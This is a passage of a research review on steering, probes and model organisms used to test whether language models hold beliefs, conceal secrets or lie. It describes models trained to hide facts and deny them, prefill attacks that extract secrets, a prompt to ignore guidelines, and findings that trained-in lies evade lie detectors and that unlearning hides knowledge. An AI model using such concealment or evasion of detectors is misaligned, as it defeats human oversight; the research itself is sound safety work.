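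In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark worked with short factual statements, such as claims about where a city is. They built a direction from the difference between average activations on true and false statements, and it also separated true from false statements on other subjects. Adding or subtracting it during a run made the model treat false statements as true or true ones as false. Directions built from averages had stronger causal effects than those from standard classifiers that were about as accurate. The direction therefore affects the model's judgement, but they measured only whether the model called the statement true. Herrmann and Levinstein's umbrella example is a harder test because the edit has to change a decision that depends on the statement.

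Suppose an unsteered model generates the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and a steered one generates the claim that it doesn't. There are three different explanations.

The model may have represented the correct answer before steering but repeated the myth because its training text often does. In that case, steering let the model express a belief it already had, and the belief reading is right. Alternatively, the vector may push the model toward whatever a textbook would say. The textbook answer is correct here, but the model would repeat a textbook's errors just as readily. That would support only the capacity reading, since it shows that the model can represent accepted opinion. The vector may also have changed the model's style. TruthfulQA is full of tempting claims that are false, so a model that becomes more sceptical or non-committal will score better regardless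 of which facts it represents. The benchmark even counts "I have no comment" as truthful. Loftus and colleagues note a related trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness.

Style is the easiest explanation to test, because a model that had only become more sceptical would do worse on surprising claims that are true. To test whether steering releases a belief the model already had, researchers can check whether it improves answers only to questions the model answers correctly in some other setting. A push toward accepted opinion is much harder to rule out, because the test requires a question on which accepted opinion is wrong and the model has the right answer. Researchers can create such cases by planting a secret in a model, as the next section describes.

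### Deception with and without instructions

More recent studies have tried to find directions for deception instead of truth. Most create their examples by instructing a model to lie, although auditors are more worried about models that lie without being told to. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two kinds of deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Every prompt contained a scenario, a fact, and a user's question about that fact. Some prompts also included an instruction to be honest or deceptive. Others included only a reason to deceive, and a second model judged whether the answer invented something (fabrication) or left out something important (omission).

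While the model was answering, the directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for random directions, so the two kinds of deception have a good deal in common. Probes trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception with 98% accuracy, while probes trained on instructed deception detected spontaneous deception with at most 89% accuracy. Steering, however, generally worked better with the directions from instructed deception. The table gives average deception scores, from 0 to 100, on the prompts without an instruction to deceive.

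| Steering | Fabrication | Omission |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 49.7 |
| Instructed direction subtracted | 1.3 | 17.4 |
| Spontaneous direction subtracted | 3.6 | 14.0 |
| Instructed direction added | 84.8 | 75.5 |
| Spontaneous direction added | 45.9 | 87.8 |

The vectors that steered best came from the last token of the prompt, as Ye and colleagues also found in other tasks. But at that token a probe predicted spontaneous deception with only 53% accuracy, so it is doubtful that subtracting the vector removes a deceptive plan. In the instructed examples, the prompts differ in whether they call for honesty, so a vector taken from the end of the prompt may work much like an added instruction to be honest. Such an instruction can improve a model's answers, but the improvement doesn't show that the model had been hiding anything.

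Luikham also counted how many fabricated answers became honest. Subtracting the instructed direction changed 97% of them and subtracting the spontaneous direction changed 86%, but random directions of the same strength changed 35% on average. Some of that 35% may have nothing to do with steering, because the count includes only scenarios in which the model had fabricated once. If its answers vary from run to run, some would have become honest on a second attempt anyway. The two deception directions clearly did better than the random ones, although the sample was small, but the random results suggest that the deception directions don't account for the whole change.

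Features identified as "deception" features may also reflect something other than dishonesty. Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, told Qwen3-4B a secret word that needed to stay hidden, then asked for the word. They counted keeping the secret as deception and identified "deception" features partly by checking whether steering them changed the outcome. Suppressing the ten that occurred most often made the model reveal the word every time. Amplifying them made it hide the word in 21% of the cases where it had been revealing it, but also made it reveal the word in half of the cases where it had been hiding it. Amplifying features that simply controlled deception would not make the model reveal the word. The two most influential features were labeled "secrets/confidentiality" and "Obscuring information", which fit a model following instructions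 at least as well as a dishonest one.

A feature that detects ignorance does not necessarily help a model admit it. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino found a feature in a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that distinguished familiar from unfamiliar names fairly well, ranking a random name of each kind in the right order 81% of the time. But steering with several features made the model hallucinate instead of matching its confidence to its knowledge.

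### Claims of experience when deception features are suppressed

All of these studies could compare the model's answers with known facts. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025) applied the same kind of steering to the question of whether a model has experiences, which nobody can check.

The researchers first found a prompt that makes models claim to have subjective experience. It tells the model to focus on its own focus and to keep feeding its output back into its input, and it never mentions consciousness. When the researchers then asked what, if anything, the direct subjective experience was, six of seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google described one in at least 96% of trials, and the seventh did so in 66%. The models almost always denied having any experience after prompts about Roman history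 or about consciousness as a concept, or when they were given no preparatory prompt. The exception was Claude 4 Opus, which claimed experience in every trial without a preparatory prompt.

Berg and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B using sparse-autoencoder features from the company Goodfire. They selected features with labels such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". After the self-referential prompt, they asked the model whether it was subjectively conscious at that moment and told it to answer honestly. In each trial, they suppressed or amplified two to four of these features together. The model answered that it was conscious in 96% of 50 trials with suppression and 16% of 50 with amplification. Six features tested one at a time had effects in the same direction. After the three control prompts, the model never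 claimed experience with either suppression or amplification.

This result is surprising if the claims are role-play, because amplifying the role-play features should then have produced more of them and suppressing the features fewer. Berg and colleagues suggest that the models may be role-playing when they deny experience. To check whether the features relate to honesty in general, the researchers also steered them on TruthfulQA. The model answered truthfully 44% of the time with the features suppressed and 20% with them amplified, and suppression did better in 28 of 29 categories. The researchers don't claim that Llama is conscious, and they acknowledge that it might imitate human descriptions of experience without representing this as a performance, in which case the role-play features would not detect it.

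The truthfulness check raises the same problem as the diamond example. It shows that suppressing the features goes with better answers to questions whose answers people know, and the argument then extends this to a question whose answer they don't. Features could pass the check by controlling honesty, how readily the model repeats a myth, or how elaborately it answers. The check is also less informative than it looks because Berg and colleagues report no TruthfulQA score without steering. If the unsteered model scored about 44%, as it did under suppression, amplification lowered the score and suppression did not make the model more honest.

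### What else the features could be changing

Goodfire's feature labels are generated automatically, as *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging* mentions in discussing the same set of features. The texts a label is based on may have more than one thing in common. For instance, one of Berg's features is labeled "Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature". Texts that fit this label are about an AI's artificial nature as well as about hiding it. If amplifying the feature makes the topic of artificial nature more prominent, we would expect the model to call itself a program, which is a denial of consciousness.

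The sample outputs fit this explanation fairly well. With the features amplified, Llama wrote that it was "simply simulating responses", that its words were "a fabrication of awareness", and that it was a machine "designed to maintain the illusion of awareness". One would expect this language if the amplified features represented pretence. With the features suppressed, the answers were short, such as "Yes. I am here. Now." These examples suggest that steering changed the vocabulary and style of the answers as well as the verdict, which is compatible with the forcing reading.

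The control prompts don't exclude forcing either. Berg and colleagues argue that the effect is specific to self-reference because steering produced no claims of experience after the other prompts. But a constant push toward "yes" rarely changes the answer when the model starts far from saying yes, as in the earlier example about Paris and perhaps under the control prompts. The rates of 96% and 16% correspond to margins of about +3.2 and −1.7. If suppression and amplification moved the margin equally far in opposite directions, each moved it by about 2.4 from an unsteered value of about 0.8. Suppose the model's trained disclaimer kept the margin at −8 under the control prompts. The same push would raise it to −5.6 and produce a yes about 0.4% of the time, so 20 trials would probably contain none. Control questions with matched starting margins would separate the two explanations here too,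 and the section on self-reports discusses this check for yes-bias further.

Berg's steering experiment also has no comparison with random features, which matters because random directions changed a third of the fabricated answers in Luikham's experiment. Still, general disruption would not easily explain why amplification and suppression had opposite effects across six separate features. A random control would be more useful here for estimating how much of the gap between 16% and 96% is due to these particular features than for ruling out general disruption.

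Another possibility is that suppression weakens the training that taught Llama to deny being conscious. Berg and colleagues tested this by steering the same features on prompts involving violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm content, which safety training also discourages, and found no systematic change. But nearly every average score stayed below 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, so there was little undesirable content for amplification or suppression to reduce. The result is also weak evidence about a disclaimer that covers only consciousness.

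Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, weakened safety training more directly in three small models from Meta and Google by ablating the direction that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The models then rated how much mind they have at 4.8 out of 10, up from 2.2. Adding a "consciousness vector", the average difference between activations for affirming and for denying consciousness, raised the ratings to 7.0. So claims of experience can increase without steering deception features.

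The consciousness vector also changed the models' answers about many things other than themselves. Ratings of the minds of technological objects rose from 1.9 to 6.8, and those of natural things other than animals from 2.3 to 7.0. Belief in God rose from 4.6 to 5.0 on a six-point scale, while ratings of human minds stayed at about 7. Kim and colleagues think that a model's view of its own consciousness may influence these other beliefs. A simpler explanation is that the vector makes the model more likely to attribute almost any property to almost anything.

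*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) provides evidence for the simpler explanation. Guan built a consciousness vector from the public examples that Kim's group had used, then asked the steered models about mental attributes and about things that are plainly false of them, such as holding a passport. In Qwen3.5-9B, answers about attributes such as having feelings differed by 3.5 points on a ten-point scale between adding and subtracting the vector, and answers about the plainly false items differed by 3.4 points. Accuracy on general knowledge didn't change. Llama-3.1-8B behaved similarly. Since nearly all the examples concerned mental attributes, the vector could represent either "I am conscious" or "I have whatever you are asking about".

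Guan and Kim studied different models, and neither group steered Berg's deception features. But the same check would take little effort on those features. If Llama also claimed to hold a passport when researchers suppressed these features after the self-referential prompt, it would be very hard to argue that suppression had made it more honest about itself.

### Whether the denials are lies

Berg and colleagues' doubts about models' denials of consciousness are better supported. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced where such denials come from in OLMo 2, a small open model whose developers published its training data. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurs about 0.3 times per billion tokens in a stand-in for the general text the model first learned from, but more than 2,000 times per billion in the example dialogues later used to train it as an assistant. When Šekrst asked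 the finished model whether it was conscious, 23 of its 25 answers were no. With a prompt to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, 19 of 25 were yes.

A model that has learned to deny having experiences will do so whether or not it has them, so its denial is almost no evidence either way. Šekrst's argument applies equally to affirmations. A report is evidence of a state only if it depends on that state. When researchers build a direction from examples of claiming and denying consciousness, and then find that steering along it changes the model's claims, they have shown that the claims depend on an internal precursor of those claims. It remains open whether anything earlier in the causal chain corresponds to experience. Berg's experiment has the same gap, although its features come from a different source. Even if the denials are a learned script, the answer the model gives without the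 script may not be sincere.

Reciting a scripted answer is a lie only if the speaker believes the opposite. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) looked for signs of such beliefs using probes, which are classifiers they trained on questions with known answers. The training data included runs in which the prompt forced the model to say "yes" or "no" regardless of the truth. The most reliable classifier's answer could differ from the model's output. For example, when Qwen3-32B denied having information about fraud or hacking that it very probably did have, the classifier indicated that the true answer was yes. On 51 questions about the model's own sentience, however, its results matched the model's denials. The average probability of "yes" was 0.12 for Qwen and 0.07 for the classifier.

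Kaiser and Enderby then repeated the questions after a self-referential prompt like Berg's. In Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of the model that Berg and colleagues steered, the average probability of a "yes" rose from 0.22 to 0.45, but the classifier's estimate hardly moved, from 0.20 to 0.22. If anything, this suggests that the claims were less sincere than the denials. The prompt also lowered the model's probability that humans are sentient from 0.96 to 0.62. Both changes move the answers toward 0.5, as we might expect if the prompt had confused the model. In *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions* (2026), the same questions about experience, asked 30 times, received less consistent answers than either unresolvable philosophical questions or questions of fact.

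The probe results also have weaknesses. In GPT-OSS-20B, the classifier's estimate rose from 0.15 to 0.27 after the self-referential prompt. Two other kinds of classifier largely followed whatever the model said. One of them, the difference between averages that Marks and Tegmark had recommended, jumped from about 0.15 to 0.79 when the prompt forced Qwen to say yes. A direction close to the model's output may be good for steering but poor for detecting what the model takes to be true, which would also fit Luikham's results. The classifier that performed best still learned from questions to which people know the answers, so it could be a human simulator, meaning that it learned what people would say. Most people would say that a language model isn't sentient, so such a classifier would agree with the model's denials.

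Llama didn't correct the claims about experience it made while its deception features were suppressed, but this is very weak evidence that it accepts them, because it rarely corrects itself explicitly even when steering makes its text plainly irrelevant. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found that when steering pushed the same model off topic, it sometimes wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question, but it did so explicitly in only 3.8% of cases.

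Kaiser and Enderby suggest that the two sets of results may be compatible, because suppressing the deception features could change what the model believes about itself instead of stopping it from lying. They propose running the probes while the features are suppressed. If the probe computes $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ and steering adds $\alpha d$ to the activation, the number inside the brackets changes by $\alpha\,(w \cdot d)$ even if the model computes nothing new. Researchers would have to subtract that amount before treating a higher score as a change in what the model takes to be true. If a change remained, the steering might have created the belief, like the electro-fink that makes a dead wire live. But Berg's suggestion that the denials are role-play requires that the unsteered model already believed it was conscious when it said it wasn't.

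## Models trained to hide a fact or to accept a false one

Nobody knows what Llama believed about its own consciousness before Berg and colleagues steered it, so researchers can't check whether suppressing its deception features revealed a belief or created one. They can avoid this problem by training a model to know a fact and deny knowing it, or to accept a false one, and then testing whether a given method recovers what they trained in. They call a model deliberately trained to have such a property a model organism.

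The design also makes forcing easier to rule out. A vector built from prompts about being tested can supply the words "This is a test" by itself. But suppose a model has a secret word, "gold", and a researcher steers it with a vector built from honest and dishonest statements about whales. If the steered model names the word, the vector may have made it readier to answer, but the word itself must have come from the model, because nothing in the whale examples singles out gold.

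A correct answer is stronger evidence that a model has the secret when the secret is harder to guess. Suppose that steering makes a model with the secret name it 90% of the time. If the secret is the user's gender, a model without it would guess correctly half the time, so the likelihood ratio is 1.8 to 1, and a correct answer raises the probability that the model has the secret from 50% to 64%. If the secret is one of a thousand equally likely words, the ratio is 900 to 1, and the probability rises from 50% to 99.9%.

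### Secrets that a model uses but denies

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of secret-keeping model. The first gives hints about a secret word ("gold", "moon" or "flag") without writing it. The second follows an instruction encoded in Base64, a way of encoding text, and never reveals it. The third gives advice suited to a woman, or in another version to a man, and denies knowing the user's gender. The training data never state the secret word or the user's gender, so the first and third kinds of model had to infer them from the examples.

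The researchers then checked that the models used their secrets when nobody asked about them. For example, they told the first model to give hints about any word it liked, and it consistently chose the secret one. All three kinds of model did about as well on such tasks as an ordinary model that had the secret in its prompt. The test resembles Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use, and the results are good evidence that the models had the information and hadn't just learned to dodge a question.

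Cywiński and colleagues compared methods of recovering the secrets by giving a smaller model, the auditor, a response from the secret-keeper and the output of one method, then asking it to guess the secret. Some of the methods needed only text. In a prefill attack, the researcher writes the start of the secret-keeper's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the secret-keeper finish it. In another method, the secret-keeper writes the user's next message instead of its own, because it may have learned secrecy only for its role as the assistant.

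Other methods read the model's activations. The logit lens multiplies an activation from a middle layer by the unembedding matrix, as if that layer were the last, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. A sparse autoencoder shows which features are unusually active. When the researchers asked the third model about the user's gender, it denied having the information, but both methods could find strong signs of "female" in its activations.

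The only method that changed the activations was adding random noise to them, in the hope of disrupting the concealment more than the knowledge.

When the researchers asked directly for the secret, the two methods that write part of the conversation let the auditor identify the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. The opening words force the model to name something but don't determine what it names, so they did not force the correct answers. Reading the activations also helped with both secrets, though less. The same readings from a model without the secret did not help the auditor, except with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. Nothing worked well on the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that English token. Asking for the word in another language, combined with a prefill, worked better.

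Noise produced a very small improvement, mainly through less coherent replies that happened to contain clues, such as emoji associated with one gender. The study did not test steering toward truthfulness.

Cywiński and colleagues suggest that the internal readings did worse on direct questions because a model can refuse without retrieving its secret. The secret would then appear in the activations on only some runs. Similarly, a model might answer "no" to "Is this a test?" out of habit, without assessing the scenario. Finding no recognition with a probe during that answer would be weak evidence about what the model recognised while doing the task.

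### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

*Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, published on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* in November 2025, compares techniques for making dishonest models honest and for detecting their lies. The comparison used five settings in which models generate statements they believe to be false, and the summary reports that simple techniques worked best. Fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised honesty from 27% to 65%. When researchers separately asked a model to classify its own statements, it distinguished lies from honest statements with a score of 0.82 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

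*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tested steering and similar techniques on secrets that no experimenter had planted. Chinese developers train their models to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often make false claims about these topics but occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they have the information. The researchers had another model generate 960 questions and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. For 90 of these, they collected over 1,500 relevant facts from an uncensored model and counted how many each technique brought out.

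They built their main steering vector from pairs of examples in which the model gives the same answer, for example, that the blue whale is the largest mammal. The user asks for accurate information in one example of each pair and false information in the other. Since the answers are identical, the vector captures the effect of the instruction. They used the other ten questions to choose the layer and steering strength. They also tried a vector built from a single pair of answers, one admitting deceptive intent and one denying it, because Wang and colleagues had found that method effective. The two vectors performed about equally well.

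Nearly every technique improved on the unmodified models, but steering was not among the best. The most reliable were fine-tuning on general honesty data, placing 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions in the prompt, and having the model continue a plain document with no chat formatting. With ten answers pooled per question, the smaller Qwen3 model revealed 26% of the facts without intervention and 73% after honesty fine-tuning. The last two techniques, which change only the input text, also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. An auditor should therefore not conclude that a model is hiding nothing just because steering fails to reveal it.

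None of the techniques used data about the censored topics, so, as Casademunt and colleagues point out, the facts must already have been in the models. It is less clear that the techniques made the models more honest, because filling the prompt with ordinary conversation and fine-tuning on a standard set of instructions also helped, and these may simply have weakened the censorship. The difference matters to anyone who would describe the resulting answers as the model's sincere view, though hardly to an auditor who only wants the facts.

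The document method introduces a censored "Chinese AI" and then asks for the answer of an "Unbiased AI", so the model may be writing what such a character would say. By themselves, answers obtained this way support only the capacity reading. Another result gives some support to the belief reading. When the researchers showed the censored models their own answers as if another model had written them, the models identified the false ones almost as accurately as an uncensored model did. A model that asserts a claim in one setting and marks it as false in another has at least some of the dispositions of someone who disbelieves it. But the models' classifications could also reflect what most sources say, which is the reporter problem from the previous section.

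Steering can sometimes draw out a concealed behaviour too. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* gives an example in which Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned to hide a quirk, conceals it without steering and reveals it under honesty steering. If the vector contained no information about that quirk, this result is hard to explain as forcing. We can't tell from one example how often this happens, and a good control would apply the same vector to a copy of Llama without the quirk.

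### Whether a model organism believes what it denies

That control is especially important for Llama 3.3 70B, which readily makes false confessions. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked the ordinary version yes-or-no questions about hidden goals and training to conceal things. It falsely answered yes to 17% to 27% of the questions, depending on the dataset. If a model with a hidden goal said yes 90% of the time and a model without one said yes 27% of the time, a yes would raise the probability of a hidden goal from 50% to only about 77%. A confession that names the goal would be much better evidence.

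Cooney and colleagues also question whether most model organisms are lying. A model trained to call the sky green might now believe it, or might have learned the sentence as a reflex, and in neither case would it be lying. They surveyed seven families of trained models and found only limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Many of the models' creators had checked only that the behaviour appeared. To show that a model is lying, a researcher has to show that it holds the contrary belief, which already requires some way of detecting lies, so the available test cases are biased toward lies that are easy to detect.

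Their own solution was to train 13 models whose written reasoning mentions the hidden fact while their final answers deny it. They also tested the models on new tasks where the fact mattered but nobody asked about it. The models trained to hide the user's gender acted on it in 60% to 78% of these cases, more often than earlier models of this kind.

They then ran four lie detectors on these models and compared the results with those for ordinary models that a prompt had told or pressured to lie. The three detectors that don't read the written reasoning had median accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies. On trained-in lies, two of them fell to about chance, at 0.50 and 0.52. The third, which probes the model's activations after asking "did you lie?", fell to 0.65. This probe still worked well when a prompt made a model keep the same secret about gender, so the training seems to have caused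 the drop. The fourth detector, a judge that reads the reasoning, scored 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning states the secret.

These results concern detection, but they also suggest caution about steering. If training a model to conceal something changes the internal signs of deception, a vector built from instructed lies may not correspond to anything in that model. There may also be no general state of dishonesty for a vector to remove. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* reports that training mid-sized models on false reasoning, even on statements that contradicted the models' existing knowledge, had only a weak effect on unrelated kinds of dishonesty.

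### Facts that researchers have implanted

In the opposite design, researchers train a model to accept a false claim and measure how fully it does. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured what they call belief depth with 24 false claims, most of them implanted one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. The claims ranged from plausible news events to an inverse-cube law of gravity. One was that cakes are usually baked at 450°F, when the real figure is 350°F.

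Their first measure is generality, or whether the model uses the claim in tasks that depend on it only indirectly. For the cake claim, they asked the model for code to control a smart oven and for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The second is robustness, or whether the model maintains the claim when challenged. In one test, they told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim over four turns. The third is internal representation, or whether the model's activations for the claim resemble its activations for true statements.

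They compared three ways of implanting the claims. The first was a system prompt, the best of 20 that another model had written to be as convincing as possible. The second was AlphaEdit, which edits the weights associated with particular facts. The third was fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat the claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

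| Measure | System prompt | Weight editing | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | High for most claims | Low | High for most claims |
| Robustness | Drops sharply under challenge | Low | High, except for some of the least plausible claims |
| Ordinary truth probe | Usually reads the claim as true | Poor | Usually reads the claim as true |
| Probe trained to find implanted falsehoods | Finds them | Finds them | Misses the most plausible ones |

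One measure of belief is not enough, as the system prompt's results show. The prompted model used the false temperature in its code and estimates, and an ordinary truth probe classified the claim as true, yet the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. It had worked out what would follow if the claim were true without being committed to it. Kaiser and Enderby's proposal to run truth probes on a steered model could mislead for the same reason, since role-play induced by steering might also cause a probe to classify a statement as true.

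Synthetic documents worked much better. The models usually defended the false claims in debate, and letting a Qwen model reason for longer made almost no difference. In one case it noted that 350°F was common advice and still chose 450°F. Results were mixed for the least plausible claims. A model trained on the inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Like Geraldine, who both denies and sees that her son smokes marijuana, this model may not have a single belief on the question.

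For the strictest measure, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and trained probes to find the false ones. The probes detected most of them, but missed every claim about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Detecting a claim this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. For example, the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and a probe could detect traces of that.

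These measures suit steered beliefs well because steering also tries to change what a model treats as true. In the office scenario, a test of generality would ask the steered model for an estimate that depends on whether the company is real, such as how many complaints the company will receive next month. A test of robustness would tell the model that someone may have altered its activations and ask it to judge from the details of the task. If steering only forces the model to say certain words, it should fail the first test, and if steering only produces a shallow role-play, it should fail the second.

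If the researcher keeps adding the vector during the challenge, the model may stand by its statement only because of the vector. The researcher should therefore also remove the vector before the challenge and see whether the model still defends what it wrote.

Even if a belief expressed under steering passed every test, the steering might have created it, just as training created the implanted beliefs, so auditors still have to run the same tests on the unsteered model.

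### Knowledge that remains after unlearning

Developers sometimes try to make a trained model forget a hazardous subject, a process called unlearning. Successful unlearning should remove the knowledge, not just stop the model from stating it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap reported that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge without removing it. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026), 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

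This is good evidence that a model can hold information it doesn't state, which is a premise of the belief reading. It need not involve deception, since training can block an answer without giving the model any aim of concealing it. The other nine models may have lost the knowledge, or may hold it in a form that this measure missed. The finding also makes a model's failure to state a fact weaker evidence that it lacks the knowledge, but it doesn't make any particular steered statement more trustworthy.

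Ablation can leave knowledge in place in the same way. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports that removing a single French-specific feature from Google's Gemma 3 stopped the model from producing French but left its understanding of French and its general reasoning intact. Similarly, if an auditor suppresses a model's representation of being tested, the model may stop mentioning tests but still recognise them. Any change in its behaviour would then need another explanation.

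### How simply a trained-in secret is stored

Secrets that researchers plant may be easier to find than beliefs that form during ordinary training. In an earlier draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained some models to keep a secret about a word or the user's gender, using narrow datasets with no unrelated conversations. This biased the models' activations toward the secret and made reading the activations look unrealistically effective at finding the secret word. For the final version, they mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation. But the secrets still came from a single round of fine-tuning, and the researchers expect that secrets that arise more naturally could be spread more widely through a model.

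Two other results fit that expectation. Sparse autoencoders helped recover the planted secrets, but when Casademunt and colleagues tried one on the censored models, they found only a few features that seemed to add information, and most were tied to words in the prompt. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get an ordinary fact wrong, although those neurons generally represent related concepts.

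A model's recognition that it is being tested is probably even less like a secret word. The word is the same in every conversation, but the model would have to judge each scenario from its details, such as an implausible invoice or a conveniently unlocked account. Researchers have also trained model organisms of evaluation awareness, which are closer to what auditors want to study but still acquire that awareness through deliberate training. A method's success at recovering "gold" may therefore overstate how well it would recover a judgement that the model was not deliberately trained to make.

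## Self-reports when a concept is injected

Model organisms let researchers check whether a method recovers a planted secret. Auditors would also like to know how far to trust a model's answers about its own internal state. They usually can't check these answers, as with Llama's claims of experience, because nobody has an independent record of the state. In concept injection, a researcher creates that record by adding the vector for a concept such as "bread" to the model's activations, then asks whether the model notices anything unusual. The researcher knows which concept was added and when, and can mark the answer right or wrong.

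These experiments test whether a model can report on its internal states at all. If it can, its answers when nobody has intervened become somewhat better evidence of what it believes. Even a perfect score would not show that the model believed anything about bread beforehand, since the researcher injected the concept.

### The injected-thought experiment

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether nine of Anthropic's Claude models could detect and identify injected concepts. To build a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activation at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for the same prompt with other words in place of "bread". In the test prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was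 about. Lindsey began injecting the vector just before this question and continued throughout the reply.

A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent and reported an injected thought before correctly naming the concept. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, no production model reported an injected thought. Some unreleased variants, which Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals, gave false alarms.

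Lindsey counts a report as introspective if it meets four criteria, including accuracy, grounding and internality. A report is accurate if its description is true. It is grounded if it depends on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. If a model calls itself a transformer because it learned the sentence in training, its report is accurate but not grounded. A report meets the internality criterion if the state influences it inside the model and not through text the model has already written. In one trial, Opus 4.1 denied noticing anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about its mental state, and only then reported an injected thought. The trial fails this criterion because any reader of the transcript could have drawn the same conclusion.

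The remaining criterion, metacognitive representation, is the hardest to test. It requires the model to register that it is in the state before describing it. Suppose a researcher stimulates neurons that make the word "love" more likely, then asks what the model is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and the stimulated neurons force the next word to be "love". Lindsey therefore asked the model whether it noticed a thought at all. A "bread" vector can push "bread" into the output but has no obvious way to produce "yes", so a model that answers "yes" would seem to need to represent its state as unusual. Lindsey treats such an answer as only indirect evidence.

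### Accepting a word that someone else wrote

In another experiment, Lindsey gave Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and wrote the model's reply for it, using a random word such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident, without asking about injections. The model normally called it an accident. When Lindsey had added the "bread" vector to the activations for the original sentence, the model did so less often and sometimes invented a reason why bread had come to mind.

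Lindsey compared this with vectors for unrelated words, to check that the effect depended on the concept and not just on any injection. Injecting the right concept after the prefilled word had no similar effect. Lindsey also checked whether the model could still copy the original sentence, in case the vector had overwritten what it had read. The effect was largest slightly over halfway through the network, whereas reports of injected thoughts peaked about two-thirds of the way through. Lindsey infers that the two abilities use different mechanisms.

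This is good evidence of grounding, because the model's claim about what it meant depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text. It is less clear what those activations represented. The vector came from a moment when the model was about to discuss bread, so injecting it may have created something like an intention. Alternatively, the model may judge whether a word fits what came before, and the vector may make the earlier sentence seem to be about bread. A sentence that mentioned a bakery might also make "bread" seem deliberate, without any stored intention. Comparing the injection with such a sentence would help separate these explanations.

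### How a push toward "yes" can go unnoticed

An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question, or less confident in its usual answer. As a control, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it normally answers no. The rate of yes answers did not rise.

Agastya Sridharan objects in *Introspection or entropy?* that the rate of yes answers is a poor measure. Raising the margin from −8 to −5 still leaves the probability of a yes below 1%, as in the earlier example about Paris and Germany. The table compares a constant push toward yes with a loss of confidence, modeled here as halving the margin.

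| Starting margin | P(yes) without injection | After a push of 3 toward yes | After the margin halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0.03% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| −5 | 0.7% | 12% | 7.6% |
| −2 | 12% | 73% | 27% |
| +5 | 99.3% | 99.97% | 92% |

Suppose the log-odds of a yes start at −8 on the control questions and −5 on the question about injected thoughts. If injection raises both by 3, the model answers yes to fewer than one in a hundred control questions but says yes to the question about injected thoughts in about one in eight trials.

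We can estimate whether this could explain the result for Opus 4.1. A starting margin of −5 is compatible with no false alarms in 100 trials. To reach a yes rate of 20%, an injection would have to add about 3.6 to that margin. The same push would raise a control question's margin from −8 to −4.4, which gives a 1.2% chance of a yes. We would need about 250 control trials to be reasonably sure of seeing one. These starting margins are guesses, but they show that Lindsey's control doesn't exclude a general push.

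In another of Lindsey's tests, the answers started closer to even. Asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without an explanation of the experiment, Opus 4.1 answered yes 20% of the time with no injection and 42% of the time with one. That is a gain of only about 1.1 in the margin, measured in log-odds. Lindsey judged just 2 of the 50 replies under injection suggestive of introspection. Some of the other extra yes answers may reflect real detection, but a modest general push toward yes would also produce them.

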